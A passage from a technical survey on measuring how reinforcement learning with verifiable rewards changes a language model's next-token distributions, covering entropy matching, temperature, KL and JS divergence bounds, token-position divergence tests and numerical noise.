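Both shrink quickly as $p$ and $q$ get closer. Changing (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) also gives the position a new first choice, but its JS divergence is only 0.051, below the usual threshold of 0.1. With two possible tokens, swapping their probabilities reaches the threshold only if the likelier token started at about 72% or more. Counting high-divergence positions will therefore miss many reorderings of closely matched tokens, which comparing first choices would find.

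Entropy can also change at individual positions while the average stays the same. If one position goes from an even split between two tokens to 90-to-10 and another does the opposite, their average entropy remains 0.509 nats, although the JS divergence between before and after is 0.102 at both. Many small changes can also offset a large one. A fork that goes from an even split to 99-to-1 loses 0.637 nats of entropy. About 98 nearly certain positions can offset this loss if the probability of each one's most likely token drops from 99.9% to 99.8%. The JS divergence is 0.193 at the fork and less than 0.0001 at each of the others.

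*Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes opposite changes of this kind in a model that reasons about images. Between steps 140 and 220 of GRPO training, average entropy fell steadily, but tokens with an entropy above 6.8 became more common. If the unit is nats, an entropy of 6.8 is equivalent to an even choice between about 900 tokens. Although the average changed in this run, it did not show that entropy was rising at some positions.

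### The change that temperature can undo

Researchers can also match entropy after training, by sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature, as in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). In one special case, this makes the trained model identical to the base model. Suppose training raised every next-token probability to the same power $a$ and rescaled the results to add up to one:

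$$q_j = \frac{p_j^{\,a}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,a}}$$

Raising every token probability to a power $a$ above 1 and renormalizing sharpens every distribution, just as sampling the base model at a temperature of $1/a$ would. With $a=2$, for example, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) becomes (0.962, 0.034, 0.004), and entropy falls from 0.613 to 0.172 nats. Sampling the trained model at temperature $a$ raises its probabilities to the power $1/a$, which restores the original distribution.

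The matching procedure would also find this temperature. If we vary the power $a$, the entropy at a position changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{da} = -a\,\text{Var}(\log p)$$

where the variance is over tokens drawn from the sharpened distribution. The rate is never positive, so average entropy on a fixed text rises steadily with temperature and equals the base model's at only one setting. There, the two models would give the same responses with the same accuracy, and no comparison of their outputs could tell them apart. Someone with access to the trained model's probabilities at temperature 1 could still see the change, which has a JS divergence of 0.035 in this example.

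The same formula shows that if two models have the same average entropy on the same text, and nobody has adjusted the temperature, one can't be a uniformly sharpened version of the other. More generally, training can't have lowered entropy at some positions without raising it at others. This doesn't follow if each model's average is computed over its own responses, as it is with the controllers described earlier.

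Uniform sharpening can raise accuracy a lot. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 1 to 0.25 without training, and its accuracy on 200 MATH-500 problems rose from 50.25% to 70.13%. If a training run had produced the same change, the model would look 20 points better at temperature 1, and sampling it at temperature 4 would erase the gain. The benefit depends on the model, though. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 0.6 points, and a DeepSeek model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics gained nothing.

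### Why temperature usually can't restore the base model

Changing the temperature divides all the scores at a position by the same positive number, so it never changes their order. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes that a classifier's predicted class therefore stays the same at any temperature. Likewise, no temperature can restore the base model's top-ranked token at the roughly 4% of positions where Zhang and colleagues found that training had changed it.

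If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% and the trained model reverses them, the JS divergence is 0.193 nats. Raising the trained model's temperature moves its probabilities towards an even split but never past it, and an even split would still have a divergence of 0.051 nats from the base model. Temperature matching can therefore bring the divergence below the 0.1 threshold without restoring the base model's order.

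Temperature also fails if training sharpened only some positions. Suppose the base model has high entropy at 10 positions in a text and low entropy at the other 90, and training squares the probabilities only at the 10 high-entropy positions.

| Model | 10 undecided positions | 90 confident positions | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.100 |
| Trained | 0.941, 0.059 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.073 |
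| Trained, temperature 1.11 | 0.924, 0.076 | 0.984, 0.016 | 0.100 |
| Trained, temperature 2 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.909, 0.091 | 0.325 |

A temperature of 1.11 restores the base model's average entropy but not its probabilities at any of the 100 positions. Most of the added entropy comes from the confident positions, which training had not changed. A temperature of 2 restores the probabilities at the undecided positions but raises the average entropy to more than three times the base model's.

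The damage at confident positions matters because there are so many of them. At a temperature of 1.5, two tokens with probabilities (0.99, 0.01) shift to about (0.955, 0.045). Over 1,000 such positions, the model would write the unlikely token about 45 times instead of 10, and it would continue from each of these tokens. If a model does badly at a matched temperature, these extra errors may be the reason, rather than a failure to learn.

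### Sharpening whole responses

Some researchers argue that RLVR does little more than sharpen the base model. This could mean sharpening whole responses instead of single tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, study the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response $y$ to a power $\alpha$:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

Sampling from the power distribution provably differs from sampling at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature reweights each next token by its current probability alone, whereas the power distribution also depends on how likely the possible continuations are.

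Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues illustrate the difference between sharpening whole responses and lowering the temperature with two-token responses. The first token is "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4. The second token's two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after "a", and 0.5 each after "b". Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and renormalizing makes "b" the first token 21.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% when each token is sampled from the base model at a temperature of 0.5. Sampling each token from the sharpened model at a temperature of 2 returns the second token to its base probabilities, but gives the first token probabilities of 0.658 and 0.342 instead of 0.6 and 0.4.

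Sharpening whole responses can even change which token is most likely. Suppose one opening token always leads to a single response with probability 0.45, and another leads to two responses with probability 0.275 each. In the base model, the second opening is more likely, 55% to 45%. Squaring the response probabilities and renormalizing puts the first ahead with 57%, because its probability isn't split between two responses. A change in the most likely token therefore proves that training did more than sharpen the distribution at each token, but it doesn't rule out sharpening of whole responses.

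The evidence that such sharpening explains RLVR's gains is mixed. Karan and Du nearly matched a GRPO-trained model on MATH-500 without training, by sampling approximately from the power distribution. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same procedure on three base models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR on MATH-500. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. Problems with the sampler may partly explain these results, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

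*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) avoids this problem by training the base model to match the power distribution. Training got much closer to that distribution than existing samplers do, but the gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had more success with a different training method, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.25% to 73.25% at temperature 1. But two models with similar accuracy may still have different next-token distributions.

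Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also developed a more direct test of token-level sharpening. If training raised the probabilities at a position to the power $a$, then

$$\log q_j = a\log p_j - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the same for every token $j$. Plotting the trained model's log-probabilities against the base model's should give a straight line with slope $a$. If the sharpening was uniform, the slope would also be the same at every position. With their method, the median slope was 2.02 on the trained model's own responses but only 1.21 on the base model's, so a single temperature could not have undone the training. They didn't report this measurement for RLVR, but anyone with access to both models could make it. The slope is unreliable where the base model is almost certain.

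### The minimum divergence behind a gain in accuracy

If a model's accuracy rises, its distribution over whole responses must have changed, and the size of the gain sets a minimum for how much. Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart the probabilities of any event can be under two distributions. Here the event is a correct response. If accuracy on a problem rises by $d$, and $P$ and $Q$ are the trained and base models' distributions over responses, then

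$$d \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \ge 2d^2$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives a similar square-root limit for any bounded reward, but points out that most learned reward models have no upper limit. RLVR's rewards are bounded because they are either 0 or 1.

Over a set of problems, the average KL divergence is at least $2d^2$, where $d$ is now the average gain. A rise from 8% to 44%, roughly what DAPO achieved on AIME 2024, requires an average divergence of at least 0.26 nats. The minimum is higher if the gains are uneven. It would be 0.52 nats if half of the problems improved by 72 points and the rest did not improve.

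We can get a tighter bound by sorting all responses into correct and incorrect ones. Merging outcomes can never increase KL divergence, so the divergence between whole responses is at least

$$0.44\log\frac{0.44}{0.08} + 0.56\log\frac{0.56}{0.92} = 0.47 \text{ nats}$$

This version is never weaker than the simple one, because the KL divergence between two-outcome distributions is at least twice the squared difference in probability, as *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) also notes.

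A simple procedure comes very close to this minimum. If the base model solves a problem 8% of the time, we can draw seven responses and keep a correct one if there is one, or a random one if not. This succeeds 44.2% of the time. Every correct response becomes about 5.5 times as likely and every incorrect one about 0.6 times as likely, while the proportions within each group stay the same. Any further change, such as a preference for longer solutions or a different opening word, adds divergence that the gain doesn't require. Real training makes many such changes, so its total is probably much larger. If every response reached the position with the swap of "so" and "wait" described earlier, that position alone would contribute 1.09 nats.

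*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that when training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and a KL penalty, the reward gain is exactly the penalty strength times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In this example the sum is 0.47 + 0.32 = 0.79 nats, so a penalty strength of 0.45 gives the gain of 0.36. DAPO has no KL penalty, so only the lower bounds apply to it.

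These bounds don't involve entropy, so a model that became more accurate while its average entropy stayed the same must differ from its base model by at least this much. If someone matches entropy by raising the temperature, the bound applies to the accuracy at that temperature. If training had only sharpened the model's distributions uniformly, matching would remove both the accuracy gain and the guaranteed divergence.

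### How the divergence divides among tokens

The chain rule for KL divergence connects this total to single positions:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. By this rule, the divergence between whole responses is the sum of the divergences between next-token distributions, averaged over texts that the first model writes. To estimate the divergence from the trained model to the base model, we can let the trained model write responses, add up the KL divergences at every position in each response, and average the sums. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) recommends this method over the common shortcut of using only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, because its estimates vary less from sample to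 sample.

JS divergence has no equally simple rule. *Sparse but Critical* derives an exact rule, but it must weight the two models at each position by how likely each was to write the preceding text. Adding up the ordinary JS divergences at each position doesn't give the JS divergence between whole responses, which can't exceed 0.693 nats however long the responses are.

The chain rule fixes the total divergence but not how it divides among token positions. In some problems, nearly all of it could fall on one token. Suppose the base model starts with a good approach 10% of the time, succeeds in 80% of those cases, and always fails otherwise. Its accuracy is 8%. If training raises this to 44% with the smallest possible divergence from the base model, the probability of the good approach rises from 10% to 45%. That first choice accounts for 0.41 of the 0.47 nats of total divergence.

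Conversely, training can greatly increase accuracy with almost no change in average entropy and no localised change to find. For example, a model might have to write "heads" or "tails" 3,000 times and pass if at least 1,539 of the words are "heads". A base model that chooses evenly passes about 8% of the time. If training raises the probability of "heads" to 51.15% at every position, the model passes about 44% of the time. The total KL divergence is about 0.8 nats, but the JS divergence at each position is only 0.00007, far below the 0.1 threshold. Average entropy falls by less than 0.0003 nats.

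In principle, thousands of slightly better choices could also add up to a correct answer in mathematical reasoning. Researchers had to measure RLVR's changes to learn that they are concentrated.

The training method also affects how concentrated the changes are. In *Sparse but Critical*, training with the tighter of two upper clipping limits changed fewer positions but produced larger divergences at the most affected ones.

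## Base and trained models compared at similar entropy

A direct test would take a base model and a trained model with the same average entropy and compare their next-token distributions at every position of the same text. Some researchers have matched entropy but only counted solved problems, while others have compared distributions between models whose entropy differed. Their results make it likely that localised changes survive when average entropy stays the same, but the evidence is indirect.

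### Matching entropy with temperature

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared Qwen2.5-7B with a 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL model trained from it with GRPO, matching their entropy after training. The researchers measured the base model's average entropy on each benchmark at a temperature of 0.6, then raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy was about the same. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the trained model's entropy was 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6 and 0.47 at the matched temperature of 0.9.

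The researchers compared how often each model solved a problem within $k$ attempts (pass@k). The trained model did slightly better at the higher temperature than at 0.6, but still worse than the base model. The paper describes the trained model as worse across pass@k, but this probably refers to larger values of $k$, because trained models led at small $k$ in its other experiments. The researchers conclude that lower entropy explains part, but not all, of the trained model's narrower range of solvable problems.

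The result is also evidence against uniform sharpening. If training had only sharpened the distribution uniformly, the matched temperature would have cancelled the effect, and the two pass@k curves would coincide apart from random variation.

Some of the remaining deficit could come from the temperature, which also adds errors at confident positions that training didn't change. This probably isn't the main reason, because the trained model's performance was fairly stable across temperatures. The base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1.

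In a separate GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, the range of solvable problems narrowed during training. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. The untrained model scored 10.2% and 69.1%, respectively. A weak KL penalty didn't prevent the loss; it left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

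The matched models behave differently, but none of this shows where their distributions differ. The cause could be a few large changes or many small ones. The entropies were also matched only approximately, and the target was the base model's entropy at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens its distribution.

The same paper includes a comparison based on perplexity, which is another average over tokens:

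$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the base model gives to the token at position $t$. For each of two AIME problems, the researchers collected 16 responses from each model. When they computed perplexity with the base model, the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They take this as evidence that the base model could already have produced the trained model's reasoning.

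But perplexity, like average entropy, can hide localised changes. A 1,000-token response that averages 0.30 nats per token has a perplexity of 1.35. If 20 of its tokens became less likely by 2 nats each, the perplexity would rise only to 1.40.

### Two upper clipping limits

*Sparse but Critical* directly compares the distributions of two trained models with those of their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on AIME problems. The Qwen Pilot Team trained both models with DAPO and varied only the upper limit for clipping updates, using the usual 0.28 for one and 0.2 for the other. Each training step used 512 problems with 16 responses per problem.

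The runs used the same base model and training recipe, but their entropy differed. Entropy rose steadily with a limit of 0.28 and collapsed with a limit of 0.2. A model that kept the base model's average entropy would therefore fall between these two outcomes.

| Measurement | Upper limit of 0.28 | Upper limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | Rises | Collapses |
| Share of positions changed | Larger | Smaller |
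| Largest divergences | Smaller | Larger |
| Average divergence at the start of a response | Lower | Higher |
| Base entropy at high-divergence positions | More often low | Mostly high |
| Top tokens with a very low base probability | More | Fewer |

The looser limit also reordered the base model's top candidates more often. With the tighter limit, the first few places changed less, but the third-ranked token sometimes came from much further down the base model's ranking. The team notes that such tokens may have had very little probability, because the trained model had come to put so much of it on the top one or two tokens.

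These results suggest that preserving entropy spreads the changes over more positions and weakens the largest ones, without removing them. A simple example shows why the largest changes might shrink. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training favours the second. If entropy collapses and the second token reaches 0.99, the JS divergence is 0.25 nats. If the entropy at that position must stay the same, training can at most swap the two probabilities, and the divergence is 0.02 nats.

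Swapping two tokens' probabilities changes the distribution much more at a confident position than at an uncertain one. If only two tokens were possible, a method that preserved entropy at every position could therefore produce large divergences only where the base model was confident. This is consistent with the larger share of confident positions among the changes under the looser limit, although DAPO doesn't control entropy at individual positions. With more than two tokens, an uncertain position could also change a lot if its probability moved to different tokens, but RLVR rarely promotes tokens that had very low probability under the base model.

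Top-p filtering may explain part of the difference in the largest divergences. A model with collapsed entropy often has only one token left after filtering. If the base model's filtered distribution doesn't include that token, the divergence reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats. The team also measured each trained model on its own responses, so the two sets of results come from different text.

After nearly twice as many training steps with DAPO and its looser limit, a Qwen3-8B model still had almost no divergence from the base model at most positions.

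### Token entropy and the variety of answers

Equal token entropy also doesn't mean that two models give equally varied answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured both kinds of variety in five pairs of models before and after RLVR. They drew 32 responses to each problem, extracted the final answers and calculated

$$H_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_j f_j \log f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the share of responses that gave answer $j$. This answer entropy is zero if all 32 responses agree and 3.47 nats if all of them differ. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

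| Model before and after RLVR | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B → ProRL | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |
| DeepSeek-7B → AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| DeepSeek-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
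| DeepSeek-14B → AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |

Answer entropy fell in every pair, while token entropy rose in two pairs and fell in three. Token entropy changed least for ProRL on AIME 2024, rising from 0.45 to 0.47. That average alone would show almost no sign of the training, but on the same problems answer entropy fell from 2.15 to 1.24 and accuracy rose from 31.2% to 45.6%.

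Models can rank differently on token entropy and answer entropy. On all five benchmarks, Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B but higher answer entropy. The two models start from the same base and have nearly the same accuracy.

To see how this can happen, we can split up the entropy of a whole response. Token entropies, added along a response and averaged over responses, give the total entropy of the model's responses. Since each response determines its own answer, this total has two parts:

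$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t H_t\right] = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{response} \mid \text{answer})$$

The second and by far the larger part is the variety among responses that reach the same answer, such as different wording or a different method. DeepSeek-1.5B averages 0.44 nats per token over about 10,400 tokens, or roughly 4,600 nats per response, and its answer entropy is only 1.30. If the model lost all variety in its answers and nothing else changed, its average token entropy would fall by about 0.0001 nats.

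Response length makes the comparison even harder, because two models with equal entropy per token can have very different total entropy per response. ProRL's entropy per token rose by 18%, but its responses became so much shorter that its total entropy per response fell by roughly a quarter. DAPO-32B's responses grew so much longer that its total rose more than fivefold.

Lower answer entropy isn't necessarily bad. Most of these problems have one correct answer, so answer entropy tends to fall as a model becomes more accurate. The measure also counts all unfinished responses as a single answer.

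The number of different problems a model can solve is better evidence of a real loss. Wu and colleagues tested two versions of ProRL on 1,547 mathematics problems, with thousands of attempts at each. The first version solved 5 problems that the base model never solved, but failed on 56 that the base model solved. The second gained 9 and lost 62. ProRL's token entropy was higher than its base model's, so a drop in average token entropy can't have caused these losses. This supports the conclusion from the temperature experiment that lower entropy is only part of the explanation.

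A simplified model of training in the same paper shows how entropy can rise at first and later return to its starting value. If a base model's responses are correct with probability $c$, and training multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^\beta$, the new probability is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}c}{1-c+e^{\beta}c}$$

Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the correct one has a probability of 0.1. Multiplying its odds by 9 raises the probability to 0.5, and multiplying them by 9 again raises it to 0.9. Entropy rises from 0.325 nats to 0.693 and then returns to 0.325, even though accuracy has risen from 10% to 90%.

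### Training that holds entropy steady

Petrenko and colleagues come closest to the condition for a direct test, because their methods kept average entropy near its starting value during training. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated apps, five of the eight methods they tried on Qwen3-8B left average entropy within 10% of where it began. The five resulting models solved 48% to 56% of the standard tasks and 25% to 32% of a harder set.

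With ADAPO, the controller that adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit, success on the standard tasks rose from under 10% to 53%. The two-outcome bound described earlier implies that the KL divergence between the trained and starting models' distributions over whole responses is at least 0.58 nats. The bound doesn't determine how that divergence is spread over the tokens.

A model's final entropy also indicates little about its entropy earlier in training. Across the runs, test accuracy was more closely related to the entropy a model maintained throughout training than to its entropy at the end. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps performed about the same. A model that lost entropy and regained it late could therefore have learned much less than one that never lost it, even if both ended with the same average entropy.

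Petrenko and colleagues report entropy and task scores but don't compare the trained model with the starting model position by position. None of the other experiments described here measured divergence in a model whose training held average entropy at the base model's level. There is good evidence that such a model differs from its base, but the claim that the difference is concentrated at a few positions depends on results from models whose entropy did change.

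The clip-limit comparison is one reason to expect concentrated changes. ADAPO moves the upper limit between 0.2 and 0.32, a range that includes both limits the Qwen Pilot Team tested. If most positions barely change at either limit, they will probably also barely change when the limit moves between the two during training.

Wu and colleagues found that a DAPO model trained from Qwen2.5-32B had higher average token entropy than its base model, at 0.29 compared with 0.18. In *Sparse but Critical*, a DAPO model trained from the same base had near-zero divergence from it at most token positions. Neither paper establishes that these were the same checkpoint, but if they were similar, changes can be concentrated at a few positions without a fall in average entropy.

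Both arguments rely on mathematics problems and on DAPO with a fixed clipping limit. Petrenko and colleagues found their closest matches on tool-use tasks, and they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole model. The arguments are weaker still for an entropy bonus, which can restore average entropy by making the model slightly less certain at many positions where it was confident. That would add small divergences across the text and make the large ones stand out less. Running the same AppWorld transcripts through Qwen3-8B before and after ADAPO training would test the claim directly.

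## How a token-position divergence test is run

A token-position divergence test feeds the same text to the base and trained models and measures how much their next-token distributions differ at each position. It doesn't use average entropy, so it can detect changes even when training keeps that average steady. The result depends on the text, the statistic and the amount of numerical noise.

### Choosing the prompts and the text

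The tester first needs prompts that resemble the training tasks. A model trained on competition mathematics may behave almost like its base model in casual conversation, so a test on conversation alone could miss the changes. Problems of medium difficulty are a sensible choice, because GRPO provides no learning signal when the sampled responses to a problem are all correct or all wrong. Both models must receive each prompt in the same format, since an instruction given to only one model would change its probabilities from the first token.

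The text to score can come from the base model, the trained model or a third source. The Qwen Pilot Team scored the trained models' responses in the comparison described earlier. Scoring the base model's responses shows how training changed its usual behaviour, but those responses may never reach some of the situations that matter. If training taught the model to check its answers, for example, the base model's text may contain few checks to compare. A tester can avoid choosing between the two by scoring both sets and reporting them separately. Text from a third source lets a tester compare many models on the same positions, but it may be unlike anything either model would write.

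If each model answers separately, we can compare the answers token by token only up to the first difference. If one response begins with "To find" and the other with "Alright", every later distribution depends on different preceding text, and we can't tell how much of a divergence comes from the model. Two responses from the same model have this problem too. If they agree on each token 90% of the time, they have only a 12% chance of agreeing on the first 20. Even without random sampling, small numerical differences can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs.

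Giving both models the same finished text avoids this problem. Scoring a text is also faster than generating one, because a model can compute the distributions for all positions in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues report that scoring often processes tokens three to five times as fast.

### Choosing a statistic

The table shows five statistics for three changes at a single position. The first is the earlier swap of "so" and "wait", the second makes the base model's first choice much more likely, and the third is a tiny change between two nearly tied tokens.

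| Statistic | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) | (0.55, 0.45) to (0.95, 0.05) | (0.501, 0.499) to (0.499, 0.501) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference (nats) | 0 | −0.49 | 0 |
| KL divergence, trained from base (nats) | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.000008 |
| JS divergence (nats) | 0.244 | 0.119 | 0.000002 |
| New first choice | yes | no | yes |
| Signed log-probability difference | +1.67 or −1.67 | +0.55 or −2.20 | +0.004 or −0.004 |

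The entropy difference does not detect the swap. Comparing first choices detects the swap but not the second change, and it gives the trivial third change the same weight as the first. KL and JS divergence rank the three changes sensibly. KL divergences also add up to the divergence between whole responses, but a single token with almost no probability under one model can dominate the total. JS divergence has an upper limit, so it is better for counting changed positions.

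The signed log-probability difference describes one token instead of the whole distribution. It is positive if training made that token more likely and negative if less likely. It needs only one probability from each model, but it can miss changes to other tokens' probabilities. If the text contains "but" at the position with the swap, the signed difference is zero, because "but" has a probability of 0.05 in both models.

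### The direction of a change

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* argues that researchers have focused too much on the size of RLVR's changes and too little on their direction. The Qwen Pilot Team compared three trained models with their base models: ORZ (Qwen2.5-32B trained with PPO), DAPO (Qwen2.5-32B trained with the DAPO algorithm), and UniReason (Qwen3-14B-Base trained with GRPO). Each model generated 32 responses to every AIME 2024 problem, and the team plotted histograms of several statistics for the base and trained models' text.

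Most values were close to zero for every statistic. The histograms of entropy and KL divergence looked nearly the same whichever model had written the text. The signed difference had a negative tail for the base model's text and a positive tail for the trained model's.

This contrast follows from the definitions. Entropy and KL divergence have the same value at a position whichever token comes next, while the signed difference depends on the token. Writing it as $\Delta$, its average over the tokens each model would choose is

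$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[\Delta] = D_{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base}), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\Delta] = -D_{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{trained})$$

The first average can't be negative and the second can't be positive. Any two different models would therefore show the same contrast, regardless of what kind of training made them different.

The histograms are used to test which of two models wrote a text, and the signed difference is the right statistic for that. KL divergence works well for testing whether the models differ at all. It would be zero at every position if they were identical, so large values show a difference even when the histograms for the two sets of text look alike.

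The team then tested which statistic best identifies the positions that matter for accuracy. They sampled each token from the base model, then used a rule based on one statistic to decide whether to replace it with a token sampled from the trained model. The entropy and divergence rules replaced the token if the statistic was above a threshold, while the signed-difference rule replaced it if the difference was below a negative threshold. At a threshold of −0.5, for instance, that rule replaced tokens whose probability had fallen by more than 39%.

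| Trained model | Threshold | Tokens replaced | Accuracy with replacements (%) | Trained model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | −0.5 | 8.8% | 51.98 | 52.60 |
| ORZ | −0.3 | 10.8% | 46.15 | 46.15 |
| UniReason | −0.5 | 5.4% | 53.65 | 54.58 |

Choosing tokens by signed difference restored roughly the trained model's accuracy with about 10% of tokens or fewer replaced. Choosing them by divergence took clearly more replacements, and choosing them by entropy took the most. Across all the rules, the share of tokens replaced ranged from 5% to 30%. Replacing random tokens improved accuracy much more slowly.

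Part of this advantage comes from the rule itself, because only the signed difference depends on which token the base model sampled. At the position with the swap, the divergence rule always replaces the token. The signed-difference rule replaces it only when the base model samples "so", which happens 80% of the time, and keeps "wait" when the base model samples that instead. The result shows that the signed-difference rule replaces tokens efficiently, but it is weaker evidence that divergence identifies the wrong positions.

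The comparison between divergence and entropy avoids this problem because neither depends on the sampled token. Divergence did better, which suggests important changes also occur outside the highest-entropy positions. When the team set each rule to replace about 8% of tokens with DAPO's, entropy selected more connecting words such as "thus", while divergence and the signed difference selected more mathematical symbols.

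The team also pushed the trained model further in the direction of its training. At selected positions, it added a small multiple $\gamma$ of the signed difference to each token's log-probability:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{trained}} + \gamma\,\Delta + \text{constant}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.1, changing 5.2% of the DAPO model's tokens this way raised its accuracy from 52.50% to 55.31%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the team tried several thresholds on the same 30 problems. Still, the gain suggests that the signed difference contains useful information about what the model learned.

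### Summarising 1,000 positions

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, training swapped "so" and "wait" at 20 positions, and the two models agree exactly everywhere else.

| Summary | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Mean JS divergence | 0.005 |
| Median JS divergence | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.244 |
| Sum of KL divergences | 21.8 |

The mean divergence looks negligible, and the median and 95th percentile show no change. The change is visible at the 99th percentile because all of the divergence falls in 2% of positions. A tester who reports only one or two summary statistics could easily miss changes like these, so it is better to report several high percentiles and the share of the total divergence at the most affected positions.

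The sum of KL divergences is the expected log-likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence that one model rather than the other wrote the text. A ratio of 21.8 nats means that the trained model was about three billion times as likely as the base model to write the response. The ratio for a single response depends on which tokens appear. At each of the 20 positions, "wait" adds 1.67 nats, "so" subtracts 1.67 and "but" adds nothing. For text by the trained model, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.4 nats, so its expected value is four standard deviations above zero. One response would nearly always be enough to identify which model wrote it, even though 98% of its tokens provide no information.

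### Numerical noise

In exact arithmetic, a model compared with itself has zero divergence at every token position, but real software introduces small differences. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) ran three models in two common programs, vLLM for generating text and Hugging Face Transformers for training, with each model's weights identical in both. The estimated KL divergence between the programs was 0.00038 to 0.00074 nats per token. The programs round intermediate results at different points, add numbers in different orders and sometimes split the same calculation into different steps. Keeping some intermediate results at higher precision reduced the divergence by 9% to 25%.

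Over 1,000 tokens, this noise adds up to 0.4 to 0.7 nats, far less than the 21.8 nats in the example. It matters much more when small changes are spread over many positions. A trained model that differed from its base by 0.0005 nats at every token would be hard to distinguish from the base model run in different software.

The number format also affects the noise. In *Relax* (2026), log-probabilities from a training program and a text-generating program had an average absolute difference of 0.0122 in bfloat16 and 0.0016 in float16. Both are small compared with the thresholds of −0.3 to −0.5 in the replacement experiment. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch in the probability of whole responses grows with their length, and that float16 reduced this mismatch by a factor of about 24. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates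 Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) made every probability match to the last bit between two programs.

The simplest precaution is to run both models with the same software, hardware, number format and batch size. To measure the remaining noise, the tester can score the same text twice with the base model, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the type of processor. The divergences between these runs form a null distribution, the results expected when the model hasn't changed.

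Karvonen and colleagues use a null distribution of this kind to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. They pool results from every set-up they consider acceptable and flag only results outside the pooled range. This makes false alarms less likely but the test less sensitive. When they pooled two types of processor, they struggled to detect that a Qwen3 model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. They detected this much better with matched processors.

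Comparisons of first choices are especially vulnerable to noise because a rounding error can swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated a model's random sampling with the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched, so up to 2% could differ without any change to the model. That figure is for sampled tokens rather than first choices, but it is comparable to the 1.0% to 4.1% of first choices that changed in Akgül and colleagues' trained models. Two models running in different software could therefore appear to disagree at many positions because of noise alone.

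Rerunning the base model provides a null distribution only for testing whether the models differ. To judge whether their differences are unusually concentrated, the tester needs to compare the whole distribution of divergences with that of a model whose changes are more spread out.

### Finding weak changes at a few positions

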